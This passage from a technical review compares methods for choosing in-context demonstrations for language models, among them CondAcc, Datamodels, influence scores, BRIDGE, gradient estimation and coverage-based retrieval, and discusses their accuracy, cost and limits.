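The two scores therefore rank examples in the same order. The last line of the derivation in Chang and Jia's appendix has a plus sign before the term for A that should be a minus, but that term is the same for every example, so the error doesn't affect the ranking.

The original Shapley value compares a set with the same set plus one example. When the number of examples is fixed, leaving one out means that another takes its place, so the score measures whether an example is better than a typical substitute. The harmless c falls from 0 to −4 because it takes a place that a more useful example could have filled. This score is sensible for choosing four demonstrations, but it doesn't test the effect of removing an example, because no prompt with K − 1 examples is ever run.

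### Accuracy and cost

Chang and Jia ran their main experiments on GPT-J and OPT-13B, an open model from Meta. The five tasks were SST-2, Subj, AGNews, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and SciCite (classifying why one scientific paper cites another). Prompts had three demonstrations for SciCite and four for the rest. To evaluate each subset, they drew 50 random prompts from it, each with at least one example of every class, and tested them on 1,000 new inputs. These are the mean accuracies over the five tasks.

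| Prompts drawn from | GPT-J, % | OPT-13B, % |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pool of 1,000 | 65.2 | 63.8 |
| 20 random examples | 64.7 | 62.6 |
| 20 examples with the best one-shot accuracy | 67.0 | 66.1 |
| The examples in the five best prompts | 69.1 | 66.1 |
| 20 examples chosen by CondAcc | 72.4 | 72.0 |
| 20 examples chosen by Datamodels | 72.4 | 69.1 |

The random subsets did about as well as the whole pool, as expected, which makes this control more believable than FEEDER's. The one-shot row is also relevant to FEEDER and LENS, because both judge each example by its effect when it is the only one in the prompt. Here, one-shot scoring recovered only about a quarter of CondAcc's gain.

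With GPT-J, four examples from the CondAcc subset also outperformed longer prompts of random examples on three of the five tasks. On SST-2, for instance, they averaged 86.7%, against 85.8% for 24 random examples. The longer prompts did better on Subj, by 6.6 points, and on SciCite, by 4.8.

Chang and Jia call their subsets "stable", and on most tasks accuracy did vary less between prompts. For GPT-J on SST-2, the worst prompt's accuracy rose from 50.8% to 68.2%. On Subj, though, the standard deviation rose from 8.3 to 10.4 points, and the worst prompt still scored 50.2%, which is chance. Calibration, which Li and Qiu also tried, sometimes did as well as the selected subsets without any search. On SST-2 with OPT-13B, it raised the whole pool's average accuracy from 68.5% to 84.7%, slightly above CondAcc's 83.6%.

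The search takes a lot of compute. Chang and Jia say it uses around 50,000 prompts per setup, although their list of setups gives 100,000 for each two-class task and 40,000 for each of the others when the pool has labels. With 100 validation inputs, 100,000 prompts mean 10 million model calls. LENS needed about 450,000 calls for SST-2, and FEEDER's default search would need 1,000 for a pool of this size. The slowest setup, OPT-13B on BoolQ, took more than 500 hours on one graphics card. In preliminary tests, the scores seemed to need at least 10,000 prompts to work well.

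These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-J dates from 2021 and OPT from 2022, and neither was trained to follow instructions, as later became standard. Chang and Jia left out instruction-tuned models because several had already trained on the test tasks. They report no zero-shot scores.

### What the kept examples were like

The 20 examples had no unusual feature that would make them easy to find. Their length and perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text) were ordinary. They were no more diverse than random subsets in wording or in sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, and for BoolQ and AGNews they were sometimes less diverse.

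Chang and Jia also compared examples by their datamodel weights, which show which inputs each example helps with. On a two-dimensional map of these weights, the kept examples formed tight clusters, which suggests that many of them have similar effects and could replace one another. By contrast, Li and Qiu had found in LENS that penalizing similar effects improved the prompt. The two results are compatible because LENS builds a single prompt whose examples should complement one another, while random prompts from a pool of 20 work best if almost any combination performs well.

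Some of the useful examples had wrong labels. In a second experiment, Chang and Jia removed the labels from the pool, paired every input with every possible label, and used CondAcc to choose examples. Prompts from the chosen subsets averaged 71.3% accuracy on GPT-J and 69.2% on OPT-13B, higher than prompts from the correctly labelled pool. For SST-2 and Subj, at least 19 of the 20 chosen examples had the right label. For BoolQ, only 11 and 10 did on the two models, about as many as expected by chance. Correcting the wrong BoolQ labels lowered average accuracy by 1.9 points on GPT-J and 0.4 on OPT-13B. The method still needs a labelled validation set.

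Chang and Jia then tried prompts with four examples of the same class. With four negative reviews from the whole pool, GPT-J scored 51.7% on SST-2, because it tended to repeat the label it had seen. Four negative reviews from the Datamodels subset gave 72.8%, and four positive ones gave 68.4%. The missing label here is an ordinary English word, so the model can infer it, whereas it could not infer the shop's F7. Both scores are well below the 86.0% average for mixed prompts from the same subset.

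The subsets also improved accuracy on data from other sources. With SST-2 examples in the prompt, GPT-J's accuracy on IMDb, another collection of film reviews, rose from 86.5% to 90.5% with CondAcc and 91.6% with Datamodels. BoolQ examples raised accuracy on an altered version of BoolQ by only 0.3 to 2.3 points across the two models.

The selected examples depended heavily on the model. The sets of 20 selected for GPT-J and OPT-13B shared between one and four examples, compared with an average of 0.4 expected by chance. The two models' CondAcc scores correlated at 0.46 on AGNews but at about zero on Subj and SciCite. The four SST-2 examples selected for both models made a very good prompt, with an average accuracy over all 24 orders of 88.6% on GPT-J and 87.3% on OPT-13B. They also averaged 89.8% on the smaller OPT-6.7B, although only one of them had been selected for that model. Agreement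 between models might therefore be a simple way to identify good examples, though this evidence comes from one prompt on an easy task.

### In-context influences

Nguyen and Wong (2023) independently developed almost the same method in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*. An example's score, called its in-context influence, is the mean accuracy of prompts that include it minus the mean accuracy of prompts that don't. They tested nine tasks on seven open models with up to 30 billion parameters, and filled the context windows with 10 to 52 demonstrations per prompt.

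Among seven selection methods ranked by accuracy on each model and task, influence had the best average rank, 2.96, just ahead of a version of datamodels without positions at 2.98. The best prompt seen during the search came next at 3.62, and random selection averaged 4.37.

The differences in accuracy were often small. Nguyen and Wong tested four models, comparing prompts made from the highest-influence fifth of the pool with prompts made from the lowest-influence fifth. The largest gap was 16.3 points, for LLaMA-13B on the science questions in OpenBookQA. The median gap across all 36 pairs of model and task was about two points, and in six pairs the highest-influence fifth did worse.

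Noise may be part of the reason. Nguyen and Wong ran each example in at least 30 prompts on average, whereas each SST-2 example in Chang and Jia's pool appeared in about 400. One example they list as harmful, from a test of physical common sense, pairs the goal "flashlight" with the answer "shines a light". Its influence was −0.19 points. If the accuracy of random prompts varied by only two points, a mean over 30 of them would be uncertain by nearly 0.4 points, so an influence this small could be noise.

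Nguyen and Wong estimated the influence of each example in each position by running four-shot prompts on OPT-6.7B in every order. Influence grew towards the end of the prompt and was about two points larger in the last position than in the first. It also varied more between examples there, so a bad example probably does the most damage just before the query.

Influence selection worked best with about eight or more demonstrations. With only one or a few, it sometimes did worse than other methods. Chang and Jia saw gains at three and four shots, possibly because they scored examples in prompts of the same length as those they tested. Nguyen and Wong scored theirs in full context windows, and an example's average effect in a prompt of 40 may be a poor guide to its effect alone.

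### Why a high score shows neither sufficiency nor necessity

A high average is weak evidence that any particular prompt is sufficient. In the shop, a prompt containing *a* is sufficient only when *a* is paired with *b*, yet *a* scores higher than *b*. The same problem appears on a larger scale in Chang and Jia's results, where some prompts made entirely of high-scoring Subj examples did no better than chance.

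The score is an even worse guide to necessity. In the shop, b is the only example that is necessary relative to the whole pool, yet its influence is zero. Including b adds three right answers on faults on average, but it takes the place of an example that might have covered the billing problems, which loses three right answers. Removing a from the whole pool changes no answers, even though its influence is +2.

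Adding up scores also misses redundancy. The original Shapley values in the shop are 4.5 for a, 4.5 for a2 and 3 for b, so {a, a2} totals 9 and {a, b} only 7.5, although {a, b} is the better prompt. A datamodel has the same limitation within a given sequence of labels, because the weight of a does not change when a2 is present. A more flexible surrogate, such as a Gaussian process, can represent this interaction. The high correlations on new prompts don't rule out the problem. If every example in a pool of 1,000 had one duplicate, only about 0.6% of random four-shot prompts would contain a duplicated pair, so errors on those prompts would hardly affect the correlation.

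The same difficulty arises when selecting training data. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) found that choosing the examples with the highest Shapley values can be no better than choosing at random. Tian and colleagues explain that a single score doesn't show what an example is good at, and that adding scores together ignores what the other chosen examples already cover. They note that the method may pick duplicates or examples from only one class.

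Their remedy, NASH, keeps a separate Shapley value for each validation input. It then builds the set one example at a time, giving less credit for helping an input that the chosen examples already help a lot. In the shop, separate influences would show that b adds three right answers on faults and loses three on billing, even though its total is zero. NASH beat ordinary Data Shapley and random selection at every subset size Tian and colleagues tried, including when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. They did not test it on prompts, but datamodels already provide a weight for each validation input, so the same approach should work there.

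Papers on prompting from 2026 still use scores of this kind. *Long-Context Demonstration Selection Using State Space Models* (2026) uses CondAcc with the model's loss in place of its accuracy. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) saves computation by using only zero-shot and one-shot prompts, so its score is similar to LENS's InfoScore and is no longer averaged over contexts. *TraceICL* (2026), which is for models that take images as well as text, subtracts a penalty if an example resembles one already chosen. Its influence score measures how far an example shifts the model's output in either direction, so an example that makes the answer worse can also score highly.

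### Influence selection on reasoning models

In *Process In-Context Learning*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested influence selection on two small reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. Both are existing open models further trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were GSM8K and three sets of harder maths problems, and each prompt had at most one demonstration.

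| Model | Demonstration | GSM8K, % | MATH500, % | AMC23, % | AIME24, % | Mean, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | none | 90.1 | 88.0 | 82.5 | 50.0 | 77.7 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | random | 89.8 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 46.7 | 76.6 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | influence | 88.5 | 88.4 | 82.5 | 40.0 | 74.8 |
| R1-Llama-8B | none | 75.5 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 46.7 | 67.8 |
| R1-Llama-8B | random | 73.6 | 66.0 | 72.5 | 36.7 | 62.2 |
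| R1-Llama-8B | influence | 74.9 | 68.0 | 80.0 | 46.7 | 67.4 |

On average, the example with the best influence score was no better than an empty prompt for either model. The loss of 2.9 points on R1-Qwen-7B is weak evidence of harm, because nearly all of it comes from AIME24, where the drop from 50% to 40% is three of 30 problems. The test also used one-shot prompts, for which Nguyen and Wong had found influence least reliable. Gao and colleagues chose them because average accuracy fell further with four demonstrations.

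Examples could still help these models when given at the right moment. In Gao and colleagues' method, the model stops when it writes a word such as "wait", describes the difficulty, and receives a worked example that fits it. Mean accuracy rose to 83.0% on R1-Qwen-7B and 72.7% on R1-Llama-8B. Random examples inserted at those points gave means of 77.8% and 67.8%, about the same as with no example.

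## BRIDGE and the few examples behind many-shot gains

Recent models can take hundreds of demonstrations in one prompt, and accuracy often rises with the number. This may be because each example contributes a little, or because a larger sample is more likely to include the few strong examples that produce most of the gain. In the second case, a short prompt could replace a long one. In *From Few to Many*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested these explanations on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, and used the findings to build a selection method called BRIDGE.

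### Ranking the examples in a long prompt

The analysis covered three tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The tasks were to work out what a pronoun refers to, name the shape that a piece of drawing code produces, and order seven objects from a list of clues. For each task, Gemini answered 75 labelled questions without demonstrations and wrote out its reasoning. Wan and colleagues kept the questions it got right, together with its reasoning, as the pool of demonstrations. The pool for the pronoun task contained 42 demonstrations.

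A pool of 42 has about 4.4 trillion subsets, so they ranked the individual examples instead of testing every subset:

1. They drew random subsets and coded each as a row of ones and zeros, with one entry per example. In the shop's pool of a, a2, b and c, the subset {a, b} would be (1, 0, 1, 0).
2. They ran Gemini with each subset in the prompt and recorded its accuracy on validation questions.
3. They fitted a Gaussian process, a surrogate that predicts an untested subset's accuracy from the results for similar subsets. Similarity depends on how many examples the subsets share.
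4. They calculated how fast the predicted accuracy changes as an example's entry rises from 0 towards 1. The average of this rate over the tested subsets is the example's importance.
5. They built prompts of increasing size, some from the most important examples and others from the least important, and ran Gemini with each.

The surrogate and the importance score are:

```
ĝ(e) = k(e) · (K + η²I)⁻¹ · g
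M(j) = mean of ∂ĝ/∂e_j over the tested subsets
```

Here ĝ(e) is the predicted accuracy of subset e, and g lists the recorded accuracies. K holds the similarities among the tested subsets, k(e) holds their similarities to e, I is the identity matrix, and η² allows for noise. M(j) is the importance of example j, and e_j is that example's entry in the row.

On the pronoun task, fewer than 20 top-ranked examples did almost as well as all 42. The rest added at most a few points of accuracy, possibly no more than reordering the prompt would. On the shapes task, about ten top-ranked examples matched or beat the 30 lowest-ranked. Accuracy on the shapes and ordering tasks peaked early and then fell as lower-ranked examples entered the prompt. But with random subsets of the shapes examples, accuracy rose almost steadily as the subsets grew, so anyone testing only random subsets would have seen reason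 to use the whole pool.

These results show that examples differ in value and that some do harm, but they are weaker evidence that a few examples dominate. Suppose 42 examples had additive effects spread evenly from +1 point to −0.5 points. Using all 42 would raise accuracy by 10.5 points and using only the best 20 would raise it by 13, even though no example stood out. Wan and colleagues also seem to have used the same validation questions to rank the examples and to test the ranking, which would favour the top-ranked sets.

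The ranking can also miss redundancy, because averaging the gradient discards this information even though the Gaussian process can represent it. In the shop, such an average would again put a and a2 ahead of b.

### How BRIDGE works

BRIDGE searches for a good subset directly, so it doesn't need to rank individual examples. It alternates between selecting a subset and using that subset to rewrite the pool.

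The selection step uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding a good option when each trial takes a lot of computation. BRIDGE tests 16 random subsets and fits a Gaussian process to the results to predict how other subsets will score. It then tests the subset with the highest expected improvement, the average amount by which the Gaussian process predicts it will beat the best result so far. A subset can rank highly because its predicted score is high or because the prediction is very uncertain. BRIDGE refits the Gaussian process after each trial and stops after 32 trials in total.

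Wan and colleagues wanted the search to favour small subsets, partly to reduce overfitting to the validation questions. At each step, BRIDGE draws a random weight β and scores every tested subset as follows, where |e| is the number of examples:

```
h(e) = max{ β · (g(e) − best accuracy so far), −(1 − β) · |e| }
```

Both terms are zero or negative. The printed formula takes the higher term, whereas the usual version of this rule takes the lower, so that a subset has to do well on both accuracy and size. If accuracy is a fraction between 0 and 1, the higher term will nearly always be the one for accuracy, and size will hardly matter. The formula may be a misprint, so it is unclear how strongly BRIDGE prefers small sets. In any case, BRIDGE returns the most accurate subset it has tested, whatever its size.

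The main experiments drew demonstrations from the same labelled questions used for validation. A prompt could therefore contain the answers to some of the questions used to score it, which might favour larger subsets. With only 75 validation questions, the standard error at 80% accuracy is 4.6 points, so the best of 32 results may also reflect a good deal of luck.

BRIDGE puts the selected subset in the prompt and has the model answer all the labelled questions again. The questions it gets right, with their new reasoning, become the new pool of examples. Wan and colleagues report results for up to three rounds of selection, with the pool regenerated between rounds.

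### Accuracy and set size

The BRIDGE experiments covered 16 BBH tasks, usually with 100 new questions each. These are some results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged over four runs, with the number of demonstrations in brackets.

| Task | Whole original pool, % | First selection, % | Second selection, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking swapped objects | 62.3 (58) | 95.8 (2) | 100.0 (1) |
| Formal fallacies | 86.2 (60) | 86.0 (2) | 90.8 (30) |
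| Adjective order | 90.2 (70) | 96.5 (4) | 94.8 (69) |
| Translation errors | 69.0 (44) | 68.8 (13) | 69.5 (7) |
| Closing brackets | 55.5 (15) | 49.2 (9) | 80.0 (42) |
| Causal judgement | 66.3 (36) | 68.3 (11) | 59.7 (4) |
| Mean of all 16 tasks | 79.6 (51) | 82.1 (27) | 85.8 (37) |

The first selection nearly halved the average number of demonstrations and raised mean accuracy by 2.5 points. Almost all of that gain came from the tracking task, which requires working out who ends up with which object after a series of swaps. Without that task, the gain was 0.4 points. On most tasks, then, the selected subset was about as good as the whole pool.

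Selecting examples with BRIDGE sometimes lowered accuracy. On the pronoun task, BRIDGE kept 28 of the 42 examples, and accuracy fell from 76.8% to 71.8%. The earlier ranking had suggested that fewer than 20 would be enough, but the search did not find such a set, or at least not one that worked as well on new questions.

The tracking result is the clearest case of a very small sufficient set. After one regeneration, Gemini answered every test question correctly in all four runs with a single demonstration, which meets even the strict definition of sufficiency. The demonstration was probably also necessary, which would make the set inclusion-minimal. Gemini had solved only 58 of the 75 labelled questions (77%) without demonstrations, so it probably would not have answered every test question correctly without one.

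That is an inference from a different set of questions, and the other sets provide less evidence. Wan and colleagues did not remove examples from the selected sets one at a time, so the 27 that remained on average after the first selection may include many that the model didn't need. They also report no zero-shot test scores for BBH. On adjective order, Gemini had solved 70 of the 75 labelled questions without demonstrations, so the four demonstrations may have contributed little to its 96.5% score.

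The original pool for the tracking task seems to have hurt performance. Gemini scored 62.3% with all 58 examples, well below the 77% it scored on the labelled questions without examples. This may be because the pool keeps any example with the right final answer, even if faulty reasoning produced it. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that such false positives occur.

### What regeneration adds

Gemini's best average was 87.1%, reached after the second regeneration with 65 demonstrations per prompt. The second selection had scored 85.8% with 37. So a few examples could provide much of the benefit of a long prompt, but a long prompt of better examples worked better.

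Selection still helped produce that longer prompt. When Wan and colleagues regenerated the pool twice without first selecting a subset, accuracy reached only 82.4%, with an average of 64 demonstrations. The two prompts were almost the same length, so the 4.8-point difference must come mainly from the quality of the examples.

Regeneration also adds questions that the model could not solve before. On the bracket task, the pool grew from 15 examples to 45 after the first regeneration, and accuracy rose from 49.2% to 76.2%. To separate this effect from that of selection, Wan and colleagues ran a version restricted to the questions Gemini had solved at the start. That version's mean accuracy peaked at 83.3%, compared with 79.7% for two regenerations without selection. Excluding the tracking task, its gain over the original pool was about 1.5 points.

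Rewriting the examples makes it harder to tell which ones matter. The single tracking demonstration contains reasoning that Gemini wrote after seeing two other examples, so this demonstration was not in the original pool. A question that was useless with its first explanation might be useful with another. Selecting examples after regeneration can show that a small set of rewritten examples is sufficient, but not that the same questions would have been sufficient with their original reasoning.

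### Results on other models

Wan and colleagues repeated the BBH experiments on four other models. The third column shows the result of two regenerations without selection.

| Model | Original pool, % | Regeneration only, % | First selection, % | First regeneration, % | Second selection, % | Second regeneration, % | Third selection, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.6 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 87.1 | 86.3 |
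| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80.3 | 80.7 | 81.6 | 82.8 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 83.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.5 | 90.4 | 89.2 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.2 | 91.0 |
| Mistral Large | 84.8 | 87.1 | 86.7 | 83.7 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 88.5 |
| Mistral NeMo | 60.3 | 58.3 | 66.1 | 61.0 | 67.6 | 59.2 | 70.1 |

Both Mistral models did worse with each full set of regenerated examples and recovered when BRIDGE selected a subset. NeMo, which has 12 billion parameters, ended 9.8 points above its original score. Claude gained less, partly because it already scored 100% on three of the tasks. All five models date from 2024, and current models probably have even less room to improve on BBH.

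Claude and Mistral Large have the same scores on the pronoun task at all five stages of BRIDGE and after both regenerations without selection, which looks like a copying error. A mistake in this one row would only slightly change the averages over 16 tasks.

On BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 62.0% using BRIDGE with 128 labelled examples, compared with 60.1% using a detailed prompt with a few handwritten examples. Fine-tuning the model with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, gave 58.2% with 256 examples and 63.8% with all 9,428. The fine-tuned models used a simpler prompt, though, which accounts for some of BRIDGE's advantage over fine-tuning on 256 examples.

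Translation seems to be an exception to the general pattern. Wan and colleagues note that, for languages a model barely knows, accuracy often rises almost steadily as translated sentences are added. Each sentence pair can supply new vocabulary, and human translations are less likely than a model's worked solutions to contain faulty reasoning.

### Cost and simpler alternatives

With 75 labelled questions, each selection takes 2,400 model calls, and a run with three selections takes about 7,400. Wan and colleagues recommend stopping after the second selection or second regeneration, which takes about 5,000. LENS needed far more calls for SST-2, but its pool was much larger and its prompts were much shorter. A single BRIDGE call may include dozens of worked solutions and require the model to write a new one.

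Much of BRIDGE's benefit remains without the Gaussian process. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, choosing the best of 32 random subsets gave 81.9% after the first selection, compared with 82.1% for BRIDGE. The difference grew to 2.3 points by the second regeneration. On Flash, the difference stayed between 0.3 and 1.3 points.

Selecting examples by similarity to the query or by diversity gave averages of 78.4% to 79.1%, slightly below the average for the original pool. BRIDGE's first selection averaged at least 3 points higher than these methods, but with the tracking task excluded, its lead over the best of them was only 0.8 points.

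Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, also found that using a whole pool of examples may not make the best prompt. They tested Gemini models on three BBH tasks, including the shapes and ordering tasks, using 100-example prompts drawn from a pool of 100. They filled between 20 and 80 places with the examples most similar to the query and chose the rest at random or by clustering, so some examples could appear twice and others not at all. Adjusting the mixture improved accuracy by about 3% to 6% over using every example once. Because the prompts were no shorter, this supports choosing examples carefully but does not show that a few are enough.

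### Estimating a subset's performance with gradients

Most of BRIDGE's cost comes from running the model on every validation question for every subset. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation*, avoid most of these runs. They start with an anchor, a random set of demonstrations S₀, and run the model with it on each training query. They also calculate how the output would change with small changes to the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its words. For any other set S and query x, they then assume that the output changes in a straight line:

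```
f(S, x) ≈ f(S₀, x) + ∇f(S₀, x) · (φ(S, x) − φ(S₀, x))
```

Here f is the model's output, φ is the embedding of the whole prompt, and ∇f is the gradient. Once the gradient is known, the output for another subset can be estimated with a little arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues estimate the loss for 500 to 2,000 random subsets. They then score each example as CondAcc does, but with estimated losses instead of measured accuracies, and keep the few examples that score best.

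They report errors below 1% in most tests, on models with 1 to 34 billion parameters. These are squared relative errors, so a reported 1% means a typical error of about 10% in the output. For Llama-3.1-8B, the squared error reached 5.2% on the prompts furthest from the anchor, which is about 23% before squaring. The method can still rank examples well if these errors average out over many subsets.

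Estimation reduced computation by a factor of 19.7 on a coin-flip reasoning task and 10.8 on SST-2, compared with running the model on the same random subsets. For a greedy search, which adds one example at a time, the largest reduction was a factor of 37.7.

On DeepSeek-7B, the selected examples gave an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 85.0% over six tasks, compared with 70.7% for BRIDGE and 66.4% for random selection. The comparison probably understates BRIDGE's ability, because the prompts had only three to eight examples and half of the tasks were sentiment classification, with little reasoning to rewrite. On poem sentiment, BRIDGE scored 26.8%, far below random selection's 55.3%.

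A comparison with longer prompts better tests whether a few examples can replace many. Ten examples chosen by Zhang and colleagues matched 150 chosen by similarity, reducing the context from 9,000 tokens to 600. They describe this as 30 times shorter, but by these figures it is 15 times shorter. Similarity is only one way to choose 150 examples, so the result doesn't rule out a better long prompt.

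Gradient estimation can also speed up BRIDGE. Zhang and colleagues report similar accuracy with 80% fewer GPU hours. But the method needs the model's gradients, so it can't be used with models available only through an API. They also have not established how well it works when test queries differ from the training data.

### Compressing long prompts with state space models

Long prompts require a lot of computation because a transformer, the usual type of language model, compares every token with those before it. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length. A state space model processes the tokens in sequence and updates a fixed-size summary, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length.

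*Long-Context Demonstration Selection Using State Space Models* (September 2026), from the same research group, uses this to test long prompts with less computation. The researchers divide the transformer's layers into four groups and train a small state space model for each. Together, these models turn a long set of demonstrations into the internal representation of 16 tokens, which the original transformer reads along with the query. The summary doesn't depend on the query, so the researchers can reuse it for every validation question.

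The state space models first learn to imitate averaged versions of the transformer's internal states, and then to reproduce its output. This training took 1.15 GPU hours in the reported setup. The relative error in the output stayed below 0.7% with 50 or 75 demonstrations and below 1.8% with 1,000, although the models had trained on prompts of 50 demonstrations.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B with pools of 1,500 examples and prompts of 50. The selection method in the last row averages the loss over random subsets.

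| Selection method | SST-2, % | Poem sentiment, % | Modular addition, % | Coin flip, % | Graph edges, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.7 | 57.3 | 53.2 | 55.3 | 48.9 |
| Similarity | 88.9 | 63.8 | 60.3 | 45.5 | 58.3 |
| BRIDGE | 89.9 | 73.3 | 70.8 | 82.3 | 76.3 |
| BRIDGE with compressed prompts | 89.9 | 73.0 | 70.1 | 82.2 | 75.8 |
| Averaged loss with compressed prompts | 95.9 | 78.6 | 81.8 | 85.3 | 83.6 |

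Compression reduced BRIDGE's computation by a factor of about 12 to 14, while mean accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. Averaging the loss was more accurate than BRIDGE on all five tasks, and running that method without compression changed its mean accuracy by 0.3 points. Compression therefore does not account for the gain in accuracy.

The random baseline for SST-2 looks low. GPT-J, a much older model, scored higher with only four random demonstrations in Chang and Jia's tests. Differences in the prompt or scoring may explain this, but a weak baseline would make careful selection look more valuable than it is. Every prompt in the comparison also has 50 demonstrations, so the results do not show whether a smaller set would do as well.

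### Choosing which subsets to test with a bandit

Another way to save model calls is to stop testing subsets once they are clearly good or bad. This is a multi-armed bandit problem in which each subset is an "arm" and each trial runs the language model on some validation questions with that subset in the prompt.

*Data Efficient Sample Selection for In-Context Learning* (V, Levi and Anand, 2026) presents DearICL, a bandit method that keeps a shortlist of ten promising subsets, along with five challengers. In each round, it tests one subset from the pair that is hardest to separate and updates its estimates. It stops when the estimates show with high confidence that no challenger is better than a shortlisted subset by more than a small margin.

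A small neural network provides the estimates. It takes the embedding of a query and the average embedding of the examples in a subset, and learns to rank subsets by how well the language model does with them. Earlier bandit methods for this problem, including CASE, used a linear surrogate. The network can represent more complicated relationships, but averaging the embeddings loses information about individual examples and their order.

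DearICL needed 2,600 model calls on GSM8K, compared with 10,200 for CASE. On AquaRat, it needed 1,580, compared with 4,360. These are the accuracies on Llama-3.2-3B when each method chose one fixed set for all queries.

| Method | GSM8K, % | AquaRat, % |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| LENS | 65.0 | 44.9 |
| BRIDGE | 64.5 | 48.8 |
| CASE | 67.0 | 46.1 |
| EXPLORA | 69.9 | 47.2 |
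| DearICL | 69.9 | 50.0 |

DearICL was no more accurate than EXPLORA on GSM8K and only slightly more accurate than BRIDGE on AquaRat. Its main advantage with a fixed set is that it makes fewer calls than CASE. All its subsets have five examples, one from each of five clusters, so it does not look for the smallest sufficient number.

The network can also rank subsets separately for each new query with little extra computation. When V and colleagues used it this way, this small model's accuracy rose to 75.7% on GSM8K and 55.1% on AquaRat, higher than with any of the fixed sets.

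## Retrieving a covering set for each query

With retrieval, each prompt has to be sufficient for only one input, so a few examples may be enough even if the task as a whole needs hundreds. But nobody knows the correct answer when the query arrives, so the retriever has to use the query's text alone to predict which examples will help.

### Choosing the nearest examples

The simplest retriever embeds the query and every example in the pool, then picks the k examples closest to the query. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* on factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. On a sample of 100 questions, GPT-3 scored 46.0% with the ten nearest examples and 31.0% with the ten farthest. On the full test set, with 64 examples per prompt, it scored 41.6% with the nearest examples and 28.6% with random ones.

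The result depends on the encoder, the model that produces the embeddings. On TriviaQA, a general-purpose encoder gave 57.5%, slightly worse than random selection at 59.2%, while an encoder fine-tuned to compare sentences gave 62.4%.

This method scores each example separately, so if one example is close to the query, its near-copies are too. Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023), in *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, illustrate the problem with a calendar assistant that turns requests into short programs. The query is "Add a meeting with Jim and his manager for tomorrow". The nearest examples are "Add a meeting with Jim tomorrow" and "Add an appointment with Jim for tomorrow". Neither shows how to look up a manager, and the model's program leaves that step out. If a less similar request, for a meeting with Doug and his boss next week, replaces the first of these, the model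 writes the correct program:

```
CreateEvent(AND(with_attendee("Jim"),
                with_attendee(FindManager("Jim")),
                starts_at(Tomorrow())))
```

### Penalising repetition

One remedy is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a rule from document search that Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, applied to prompts. It picks examples one at a time, and each new example j is the one with the highest value of:

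```
λ · sim(query, j) − (1 − λ) · (highest sim(j, i) over the examples i already chosen)
```

With λ at 1, MMR is ordinary similarity retrieval. On an OpenAI model from 2022, MMR raised average accuracy over three reasoning tasks from 72.8% to 74.7%. It worked best with λ around 0.5 or 0.6, where accuracy on GSM8K was 68.2%, compared with 66.7% for the nearest examples and 63.5% with λ at 0, which ignores relevance.

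Ye and colleagues also tested whether a model can combine examples that each show only part of a procedure, in this case taking the last letters of two words and joining them. They blanked out the step that finds the letters in some demonstrations and the step that joins them in others. GPT-3 scored 16.0% when every demonstration lacked the finding step, 49.5% when every demonstration lacked the joining step, and 56.5% with a mixture, close to the 59.0% it scored with complete explanations. A similar test on GSM8K, which mixed addition problems with multiplication problems, gave a gain of less than two points on the strongest model.

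MMR rewards any difference between examples, whether or not it matters for the query. A request for a weather forecast is also unlike the two requests about Jim, but it wouldn't help with a query about his manager.

### Covering the query

Gupta and colleagues instead reward an example for showing something in the query that the other examples don't. They divide the query x into aspects and score a set of demonstrations Z as follows:

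```
setcov(x, Z) = sum over aspects s of x of [ max of c(s, z) over all z in Z ]
```

Here c(s, z) measures how well demonstration z covers aspect s. Only the best value for each aspect counts, so a second demonstration that covers the same aspects adds nothing unless it covers at least one of them better.

In the main version, Set-BSR, the aspects are the query's tokens. For each token, c is the highest similarity between its embedding and that of any token in the demonstration. The embeddings depend on the surrounding words, so "boss" can match "manager" well.

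For the calendar query, we can use four larger aspects and invented values:

| Demonstration | Meeting | Jim | His manager | Tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: meeting with Jim tomorrow | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| B: appointment with Jim for tomorrow | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| C: meeting with Doug and his boss next week | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

Ranking the demonstrations separately selects B and A, which together cover 3.2. The greedy procedure also starts with B, but then compares how much each remaining demonstration would add. A would add 0.1 by matching "meeting" more closely, and C would add 0.7 by covering the manager. The procedure therefore picks C, and B and C together cover 3.8.

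Greedy selection works well here because set coverage is submodular, which means that an example never adds more to a set than to a subset of it. For example, C adds 2.8 to an empty prompt but only 0.7 to a prompt that already contains B. Set coverage is submodular for any definition of c, because the maximum of a set of values is submodular and so is a sum of submodular functions.

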